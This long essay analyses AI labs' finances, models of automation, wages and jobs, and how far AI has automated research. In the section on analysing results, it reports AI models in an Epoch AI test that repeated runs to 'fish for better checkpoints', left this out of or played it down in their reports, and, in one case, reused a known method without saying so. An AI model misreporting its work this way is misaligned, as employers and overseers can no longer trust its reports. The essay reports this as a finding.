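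Anthropic's margin could improve if it rented more of its computing on long contracts. If such contracts had halved the cost of the computing it rented at short notice, it would have saved $2.5 billion in the quarter, and its adjusted margin would have been about 30 per cent instead of 15. Computing cost only 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, before Anthropic rented so much at short notice. A mature lab might also spend a smaller share of its revenue on developing new models, though probably not while free models are only three months behind.

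Customers have shown few signs of leaving so far. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total. In September, 11,900 customers were paying it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what businesses spend on access to language models for their own software. Menlo held about $25 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price, but Anthropic's accounts also show that many businesses prefer its models to cheaper ones.

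It is harder to judge whether growth will last. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. You and Bye consider two explanations for this year's boom. It may be a single burst that began in late 2025, when AI became good enough to write software with little help. OpenAI had a similar burst after it launched ChatGPT, with revenue growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then tripling in 2024. The other possibility is that AI will reach further thresholds, such as running large projects or doing office work outside software, and that each will bring another burst.

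OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, then stayed flat for two months after a new model disappointed customers. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but investors who pay 31 times revenue are counting on many years of fast growth.

You and Bye suggest watching whether the two labs' combined annualized revenue, about $105 billion in August 2026, passes $300 billion by August 2027. If it does, and the models keep improving until then, they expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again. A trillion dollars would still be only a fifth of the revenue Damodaran thinks the industry needs within ten years.

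## What one remaining human task does to jobs, wages and the value of AI

The labs can earn trillions of dollars from saved wages only if employers pay for much less human work. Sceptics doubt this can happen while AI still needs people in the loop. In economists' models, when machines do all but one of the tasks in a job, the number of jobs can fall by four-fifths or triple, and pay can rise or fall. The outcome depends mostly on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper, how many people can do the last task, and what the AI costs.

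### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a product takes ten one-hour tasks to make, workers earn $30 an hour, and labour is the only cost. The product then costs $300. If AI takes over nine of the tasks at negligible cost, a worker needs one hour per product instead of ten, so she makes ten times as many, and each one costs $30.

What happens to jobs depends on the demand elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price falls to a tenth, customers buy 10ᵉ times as much, where e is the elasticity. Each product needs only a tenth of the labour, so:

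jobs after ÷ jobs before = 10ᵉ ÷ 10 = 10ᵉ⁻¹

At an elasticity of 0.3, customers buy twice as much and a fifth of the jobs remain. At 1.5, they buy almost 32 times as much, and there are about 3.2 times as many jobs. Farming resembled the first case, and nineteenth-century weaving resembled the second.

This simplified calculation assumes that competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving, that hourly pay stays the same, and that employers can find as many workers as they want. It also uses a single elasticity for a tenfold fall in price, although demand could grow quickly at first and then level off, as it did for cloth. Economists have little evidence on how much more software or legal advice people would buy at a tenth of today's price.

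The result also changes if the lab charges for the AI. The nine tasks used to cost $270 in wages, so the lab can't charge more than that. The table shows how many of the original 100 jobs remain at different charges, and what the lab earns for every $100 that employers used to pay in wages.

| Lab's charge for nine tasks | Price of the product | Jobs, elasticity 0.3 | Lab's revenue, elasticity 0.3 | Jobs, elasticity 1.5 | Lab's revenue, elasticity 1.5 |
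|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | 20 | $0 | 316 | $0 |
| $30 | $60 | 16 | $16 | 112 | $112 |
| $60 | $90 | 14 | $29 | 61 | $122 |
| $135 | $165 | 12 | $54 | 25 | $110 |
| $270 | $300 | 10 | $90 | 10 | $90 |

In every case in the table, a person does one task in each product, yet the number of jobs ranges from 10 to 316. So the sceptics' premise that AI doesn't replace workers while it needs a person in the loop is wrong as a general rule, though it can hold where demand is elastic and AI is cheap.

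Even at an elasticity of 1.5, jobs grow only if the lab charges less than about $35, or 13 per cent of the wages its AI replaces. A lab without competitors would earn the most by charging $60, and 39 of the 100 jobs would disappear. But it would earn nearly as much at $30, and employment would then rise. So when demand is elastic, a lab can have high revenue without job losses. At an elasticity of 0.3, the lab earns more the more it charges, and nearly all of its revenue comes from wages that employers no longer pay. Competition between labs would push the price towards the cost of computing, which is close to zero in this example.

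### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

For the economy as a whole, many economists use a model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that treats all production as a collection of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Restrepo reviews the model in *Automation* (2023).

In the simplest version, buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task, whatever it costs. The labour share is then:

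labour share = spending on tasks that people do ÷ spending on all tasks

If people do 60 out of 100 equally valuable tasks, they receive 60 per cent of income. If AI takes over 10 of those tasks, people's share falls to 50 per cent. Economists call this loss of demand for workers the displacement effect.

The average wage can rise even if the labour share falls, because it equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. A drop in the share from 60 to 50 per cent would cut the average wage by a sixth if output per worker stayed the same. But AI also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that people still do. This is called the productivity effect. In this example, the average wage rises if output per worker grows by more than a fifth.

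The productivity effect is weak if AI costs almost as much as the people it replaces. In the bottom row of the table above, 90 workers lose their jobs and customers still pay $300.

New tasks can offset displacement. If 25 equally valuable tasks appear and people do all of them, people will do 75 of 125 tasks, and their share will return to 60 per cent. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, summarise Acemoglu and Restrepo's suggestion that researchers may have been inventing new tasks about as quickly as they automated old ones. That would explain why labour's share was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, but it doesn't guarantee that new tasks will keep up with AI.

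In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) instead treat new work as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model every task is essential, so an additional task could reduce output by adding another potential bottleneck.

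### When every task is essential

In reality, the share of their money that buyers spend on each task varies. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can make up for having little of one task by using more of another. If σ is below 1, using more of other tasks makes up poorly for the shortage, so the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links or bottlenecks, limit total output. For example, a restaurant with only one cook can't serve many more dinners by adding ovens.

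Aghion and colleagues derive a formula for how income divides between workers and the owners of machines:

capital's share ÷ labour's share = (a ÷ (1 − a))^(1/σ) × (K ÷ L)^(1 − 1/σ)

Here a is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of labour. One unit of machinery does as much of an automated task as a worker could. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes simpler:

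capital's share ÷ labour's share = (a ÷ (1 − a))² ÷ (K ÷ L)

Suppose machines do half of all tasks and there are two units of machinery per worker. Labour then receives two-thirds of income. If machines' share of tasks rises to 60 per cent, labour's share of income falls to 47 per cent, but it returns to two-thirds if machinery then grows to 4.5 units per worker. Automating more tasks takes income away from workers, but adding or improving machines on tasks that are already automated returns some of it, because machine work becomes so cheap that people spend less on it in total.

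Aghion and colleagues also give an example in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, yet they still receive about two-thirds of all income because their work is essential and scarce. This only happens if automation proceeds at just the right speed, and Aghion and colleagues write that economists don't know enough about how automation happens to say whether it will do so.

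Jones and Tonetti ask how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

They apply this to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and to half of all paid work, which makes up about a third.

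| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which gives a gain of just under 20 per cent in the second case. A similar gain worldwide would be worth a little over $20 trillion a year. If AI companies collected a fifth of that, they would earn over $4 trillion, not far below the $5 trillion that Damodaran's prices for the whole industry require. Weak links can therefore make AI's effect on growth look disappointing without ruling out the revenue that investors need.

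AI companies may not collect the value their technology creates. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, so the price of an infinitely abundant service falls to zero. In one of their long-run cases, machines become infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks but are never able to do the other 5 per cent. Output rises 3.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and 20-fold if it is 0.5, after which growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. All income then goes to labour, so AI companies would be paid little even though their machines did almost all the tasks.

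Jones and Tonetti cite computing as evidence that the elasticity is below 1. As transistors multiplied, computing's share of income in private business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. Many studies have estimated how easily machinery in general can replace labour, typically finding values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit for σ, but nobody has directly measured how easily one task can make up for another throughout the economy. The table shows how much the results depend on σ.

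They also needed estimates of how quickly automation had happened in the past, and took them from ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". Those estimates imply that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They forecast that annual economic growth will reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but that incomes will become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has.

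Coey (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026) thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement about growth between economists and AI researchers. Charles Jones (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) expects the largest gains only after machines have taken over the great majority of weak links.

### Who is paid for the last task

A high labour share doesn't mean that everyone who does a bottleneck task is well paid. In the ten-task example, suppose AI is free, the elasticity is 1.5, and only the original 100 workers know how to do the last task. They can make ten times as many products as before, but customers would want 32 times as many at $30, so the price settles at about $65. Each worker makes one product an hour and earns $65 instead of $30. If anyone could learn the task in a morning, new workers would join until pay fell back to $30, and there would be 316 jobs.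 Pay differs between the two cases only because of how many people can do the work.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) finds this difference in two office jobs. Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with problems that required training, so fewer people could do the job. Their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more difficult tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, but their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

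Autor and Thompson tested whether this pattern was general by comparing official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They estimated the expertise each task required from the words in its description, assuming that expert work is described with rare, field-specific words. When an occupation lost its less expert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall relative to other occupations, and the reverse tended to happen when it lost expert tasks.

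Part of the rise in accounting clerks' average pay may come from less expert clerks leaving. Autor and Thompson (2026) say in *Beyond Job Displacement* that this kind of automation "winnows out less expert workers". Clerks who lost their jobs because they couldn't do the harder work didn't benefit from the rise.

Autor and Thompson attribute the fall in jobs to a shortage of qualified people, but they assume that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above 1. They acknowledge that customers may instead have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. If so, accounting clerks resemble the farmers more than the skilled workers who do the scarce last task, and training more clerks would have pushed down their pay without creating many jobs.

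The clerks also show why pay is a poor guide to how much labour AI has replaced. Assuming hours per worker didn't change, the total pay of accounting clerks fell by only about 5 per cent while their number fell by almost a third. Edhan and Hellman (2026) model a more extreme case in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, where a job still needs a person as long as one of its core tasks does. As automation nears completion, total labour income can shrink because fewer of these jobs remain, while their average pay stays the same or rises.

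How much of the saving from AI the labs can capture depends on how many people can do the remaining task. A hospital that needs scarce specialists to run its new AI system may have to pay them a large part of what it saves. If almost anyone can supervise the system, the hospital and the lab can split the saving.

### Doing the last task better

The worker in the ten-task example uses her nine free hours to make more products, but she could instead spend them doing the last task better. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe, or a programmer whose code only partly works, hasn't done the job. Economists describe such work with an O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

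Suppose a product works only if ten tasks all go right, and a worker gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Only 60 per cent of the products will work. If AI takes over nine of the tasks and gets each right 99 per cent of the time, 87 per cent will work. The worker's care on the last task also becomes more valuable. Raising her success rate on that task from 95 to 99 per cent now adds 3.7 working products in every hundred, compared with 2.5 when she did all ten tasks. Her employer may therefore want her to spend longer on it, even if customers don't want any more products.

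Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, develop this idea into a model in which workers divide a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken over. Labour income can rise under partial automation, because better work by machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They conclude that common measures of AI's threat to jobs, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate how many workers it will displace. This supports the sceptics only where extra time improves the result and customers will pay for the improvement. Extra time would do little to improve invoice checking, for example.

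The same model implies that jobs may change suddenly. AI that is slightly worse than a person at three tasks may not be worth using for just one of them. Using it for all three could free enough time for the worker to do the remaining tasks much better, so a small improvement in AI may lead a firm to hand over all three at once.

### Producing work and judging it

In practice the last human task is often checking. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work into execution, which produces a first version of something, and evaluation, which determines whether it is good enough to use. He assumes that some fraction of evaluation will always need people because somebody has to take responsibility for the result. The human labour needed for a fixed amount of output is then:

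human labour = execution share × human work still needed per execution task + evaluation share × fraction of evaluation that stays human

In Gan's example, people initially do all of the execution and always do half of the evaluation. If execution is 60 per cent of an occupation's tasks, human labour starts at 0.8 units, with 0.6 for execution and 0.2 for evaluation. When AI reduces the human part of execution by 10 per cent, total human labour falls by 7.5 per cent. If execution is 40 per cent of tasks, it falls by 5.7 per cent.

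If AI took over execution entirely, both occupations would still have people in the loop, but the first would keep a quarter of its labour and the second 43 per cent. These results depend on the assumption that half of evaluation stays human, a fraction Gan doesn't measure. It could differ between, say, surgery and advertising, where the law and the consequences of mistakes are very different.

Cheaper execution may also produce more work than people can check. Gan expresses this as:

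share checked = share that software can check + the rest × (human checking capacity ÷ human checking needed)

Suppose software can check 20 per cent of the output and people have time for half of the rest. Together they check 60 per cent. If AI then doubles the output, the same people and software can check only 40 per cent. A customer who won't use unchecked work has no reason to buy the additional output, so a shortage of checkers limits what the lab can sell as well as what the customer can produce. This limit is weakest in areas such as formal mathematics, where software can do nearly all the checking.

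Gan looks for signs of such a shortage at ICLR, an AI research conference. Since 2021 its organisers have got about four reviews per paper even as submissions grew. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their judgements. That could mean reviewers are overstretched, though many other things changed at the conference over the same period.

The most serious shortage may take longer to appear. Junior workers learn to judge work by doing it, so if firms stop hiring juniors because AI carries out the work, they will have fewer experienced evaluators years later. In Gan's model, the number of senior evaluators doesn't change until the smaller group of juniors reaches seniority, so firms could cut junior jobs for years without noticing a problem. Once the shortage arrived, the remaining evaluators might become very well paid, and AI would be less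 useful to firms that couldn't find any.

Nobody has tested that prediction yet, and Gan's other evidence is mixed. He scored more than 19,000 official task descriptions by how much execution they involve, and found that white-collar employment had grown more slowly in execution-heavy occupations. But this was already true in the years after 2012 and didn't change after 2022, when generative AI became popular. He found no effect on younger workers' employment. His measure seems to reflect a long-running shift in office work more than any effect of AI so far.

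### When partial automation is cheaper

An employer may keep people on a task even where AI could do all of it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that this is often cheaper because the last errors are the most expensive to remove. AI improves as developers use more data, more computing power and larger models, but each increase helps less than the one before. Going from good to nearly perfect can therefore cost many times as much as becoming good.

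An invented example shows how this affects a firm that spends $100,000 a year on a task and can develop one of three AI systems:

| | Good | Very good | Nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing the system, per year | $20,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Wages saved per firm | $80,000 | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain if one firm pays the whole cost | $60,000 | $35,000 | −$100,000 |
| Gain per firm if 100 firms share the cost | $79,800 | $94,400 | $98,000 |

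A firm on its own would choose the good system and keep people for a fifth of the work, while a hundred firms sharing the cost would choose the nearly perfect one and keep nobody. The table leaves out the cost of running the AI, which rises with use and can't be shared in this way.

Li and colleagues applied their own version of this calculation to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products. They used a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to find out how accurate the AI would have to be. If each firm develops its own system, it pays to automate only about 11 per cent of this work, measured by what employers spend on it, and mostly by automating part of a task. When many firms share a system, the percentage rises sharply, and firms that use AI typically leave only a small part of the task to people.

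Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome, not just a stage before full automation. Their results on sharing count against this conclusion for the big AI labs, which can spread the cost of one model over a huge number of customers. The conclusion is more persuasive where every customer needs something different. In Patel's example, each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so only one customer would pay to remove the last errors. The calculation also covers only computer vision, so the 11 per cent figure is weak evidence of how much writing or programming would be worth automating.

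The position of the human task also matters. If AI does the first nine steps of a process and a person does the tenth, the work changes hands once. If the ten steps alternate between AI and people, it changes hands nine times, and somebody may have to explain or check it each time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that steps done by AI tend to occur in chains, and that firms use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. Replacing one human step in the middle could therefore save much more than the time that step takes, because it would join two chains of AI steps.

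Firms can also rearrange jobs so that one specialist does the human steps for several teams. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that estimates of AI's effects can be wrong in either direction if they ignore such changes. Most of the models above take the list of tasks in a job as given, so they can predict what happens to today's jobs but not how many differently designed jobs will replace them.

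### When no bottleneck remains

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo, an economist at Yale who has advised Anthropic since 2025, studies what happens if AI eventually learns the last task too. He assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. His model doesn't provide evidence for either assumption.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but it also needs either more and more bottleneck work or for that work to become extremely valuable. Because the number of people is limited while computing keeps growing, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work. People may work alongside it, or do supplementary work that isn't worth the computing needed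 to replace them.

Wages then can't exceed the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, say $5 an hour. This limit applies even to supplementary work that AI never does, because employers would switch to AI if people charged more.

High pay for a bottleneck task doesn't show that the pay will last. Consider the worker who earned $65 an hour for the last of ten tasks. If computing is plentiful when AI becomes able to do her task, her pay immediately drops to $5. If computing is scarce, firms don't use AI for the task until it costs no more than her wage, so her pay doesn't drop suddenly.

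Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. He reasons that some of them could always move to a place without AI and produce what they used to, so employers elsewhere would have to match what they could earn there. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, accept that wages could collapse below what people need to survive. They differ mainly in how they treat land, energy and other scarce resources. Restrepo's argument works if computing and labour are the only things in short supply, but he acknowledges that it fails if people without AI can't afford the land they need because AI companies will pay more for it. Even if total pay rises, many workers could lose most of their pay.

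Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. Computing would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to equal all eight billion human brains. If it doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years. But AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same work, and nobody has measured how much it needs for most jobs.

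In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power and none to the inventors of the AI, because he assumes everyone can use the methods for turning computing into work. A lab that owned its data centres would do well, but one that rented them would earn nothing from having the best model. Shareholders who expect to profit from full automation therefore have to assume that labs can keep their methods to themselves or will own a great deal of the hardware.

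Restrepo treats scientific work separately because it doesn't produce goods directly but makes all other work more productive later. He assumes that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If people do the research, technology can keep improving only as fast as the number of researchers grows. Once AI does every kind of research, computing takes the place of researchers:

growth of technology = growth of computing ÷ β

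growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/β)

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing grows by 20 per cent a year, technology improves by 10 per cent a year and output grows by 30 per cent. The best plan would be to use a large share of computing for research at first, because early discoveries are useful for longer, and then gradually reduce that share to about a third.

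In this model, growth is fast but never explodes, because Restrepo fixes the growth rate of computing in advance. Jones and Tonetti let a richer economy build more machines and pay for more research, and in their model full automation leads to an explosion. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about investment, and no fully automated economy exists to test those assumptions against.

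Both models also require AI to do all the essential research tasks, including physical work in laboratories. Charles Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI can't make those decisions, and more calculation can't make up for slow decisions, the pace of discovery will still depend on how many good decisions scientists can make.

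## How far scientific work has been automated, and what that is worth

The sceptics' fourth premise, that AI will go on needing people in the loop, is hardest to defend in research. During 2026 AI models settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and did a growing share of the work of improving AI. People still choose most of the questions, do most of the laboratory work and decide which results to trust. Even if AI took over all this work, researchers' combined wages are too small to supply the revenue that AI companies' valuations require.

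How much AI does depends on the stage of the research.

| Stage | AI alone | AI under direction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Proposes ideas | Suggests the next step | Set goals and abandon projects that aren't working |
| Running experiments | Writes and runs code | Plans laboratory work | Do most physical experiments and all clinical trials |
| Analysing results | Processes data | Draws conclusions, some of them misleading | Decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
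| Proving and writing up | Proves theorems | Drafts papers | Explain why a result matters |
| Checking | Writes proofs that software can check | Criticises drafts | Confirm that the proof is of the right theorem |

### Choosing the question

AI can suggest good ideas for research, but it is worse at judging which of them deserve more work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent with six days to answer it, computing power for experiments, full web access and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The researchers who wrote the papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

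The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of fixing the research. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

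Two papers is a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

AI's judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, because somebody has already set the goal.

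Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. So, at least in programming, AI has been most useful to experts so far.

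### Running the experiments

When an experiment runs on a computer, AI can do nearly all the work. The agents that failed as researchers completed all the engineering for their projects without human help. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's October filing.

Physical experiments are harder to automate. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, described an AI system called Robin that suggested an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin generated the hypothesis, planned the experiments and analysed the data, but people did the laboratory work.

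Robots can do some of that work. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, which combines robots with AI, reported that it had made 41 out of 58 target materials in 17 days. But the results still needed expert checking. Chemists who re-examined them in 2024 concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the automated analysis had misidentified known compounds as new ones.

Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for a lung drug and to design the molecule. It then had to give the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. The results, published in 2025, were encouraging, but the company still needs larger trials to show that the drug works. A better AI model could have designed the molecule sooner, but the patients would still have needed 12 weeks of treatment.

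As AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck is likely to move to later ones, such as testing and checking. Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours of a 40-hour week. If she spends all seven on more research of the same kind, she can do about 20 per cent more. If she spends them producing hypotheses that nobody has time to test, the gain is much smaller, and her employer has less reason to pay for more AI.

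### Analysing the results

AI agents sometimes misreport their own results, so their analysis takes a lot of work to use. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Researchers had recently published a method called SDPO, in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that was as good. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

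Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch adjusted for that. The method also seemed to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. They had repeated almost identical training runs, and because results vary by chance, keeping the best one makes even a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it ran the repeats "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report.

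An employer who receives such a report has to pay somebody to go through all of it. Owen and Bye say this undercuts the value of using AI for research. The office reports that took six hours each to check had the same problem, but here the AI makes its mistakes harder to see.

Newer models did better on Epoch's test but still didn't match SDPO, even though the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Even models that could recall the method struggled to make it work, so the failures weren't only due to a lack of ideas. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work as a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

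### Proving theorems

In mathematics, AI needs much less human help. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on about 9 per cent. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

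A success rate of nine per cent is extraordinary for open problems in mathematics, though it would be poor for an accountant. Failed attempts also take little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

An earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That $200 would pay for less than three hours of work by a mathematician who costs an employer $150,000 a year. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, which probably cost more than finding the solutions.

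These prices show how badly wages can predict revenue. If each result would have taken a mathematician a year, the ten would be worth $1.5 million by the method that produced Anthropic's $30 trillion market. At OpenAI's prices, a customer would have paid $2,000 for them. OpenAI could charge more if it had no rivals, but few customers would pay $150,000 for a theorem, and universities employ most mathematicians partly to teach.

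Mathematicians had also already decided that these questions were worth answering and stated them precisely. Choosing and stating questions is a large part of the work in fields without a list of open problems.

### Checking the proofs

A long proof can take an expert weeks to check. Even at one week each, checking all 722 manuscripts would take one mathematician about 15 years. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

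Software can now do much of this checking. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Translating a proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work, but AI can now do it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers this way.

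Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three OpenAI withdrew did not. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches the one in the paper. If a model tried to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the proof could pass Lean's check without establishing the intended claim.

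Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, says that 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. Xena recommends a set of tests for AI-written code, but as of November nobody had applied them systematically to OpenAI's release.

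Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, divides the work in the same way. Software checks the proofs, and people must check that the formal statements match the papers. This keeps a person in the loop, but reading a page of definitions takes far less time than checking fifty pages of argument. Mathematics therefore supports the fourth premise only in the sense that matters least for revenue.

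Other human work is harder to reduce. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says they also wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and why it mattered. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of translating all of mathematics into Lean, but warn that hasty, poor work could cause lasting damage. They want experts to coordinate the translation, which would create some new tasks for people as AI takes over old ones.

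Few other sciences have anything like Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. No program can confirm that a drug is safe or that a historical explanation is right, so the speed at which AI has taken over proofs is a poor guide to how fast it will take over the rest of research.

### AI that improves AI

AI research lies between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers and often end in a score, but researchers still have to decide what to try. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By that estimate, people still led about three-quarters of the work, even though AI writes more than nine-tenths of the company's code. The percentage also depends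 on how research is divided into tasks. Epoch AI has drafted a list of over sixty tasks, with a score from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates each.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, has tried to find out how much all this speeds up progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

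*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the answer ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and was only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't follow most of the reasoning.

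A doubling of progress implies a much bigger change in the work of each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation below follows her reasoning, with the simplest numbers that fit it:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing for training. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total.
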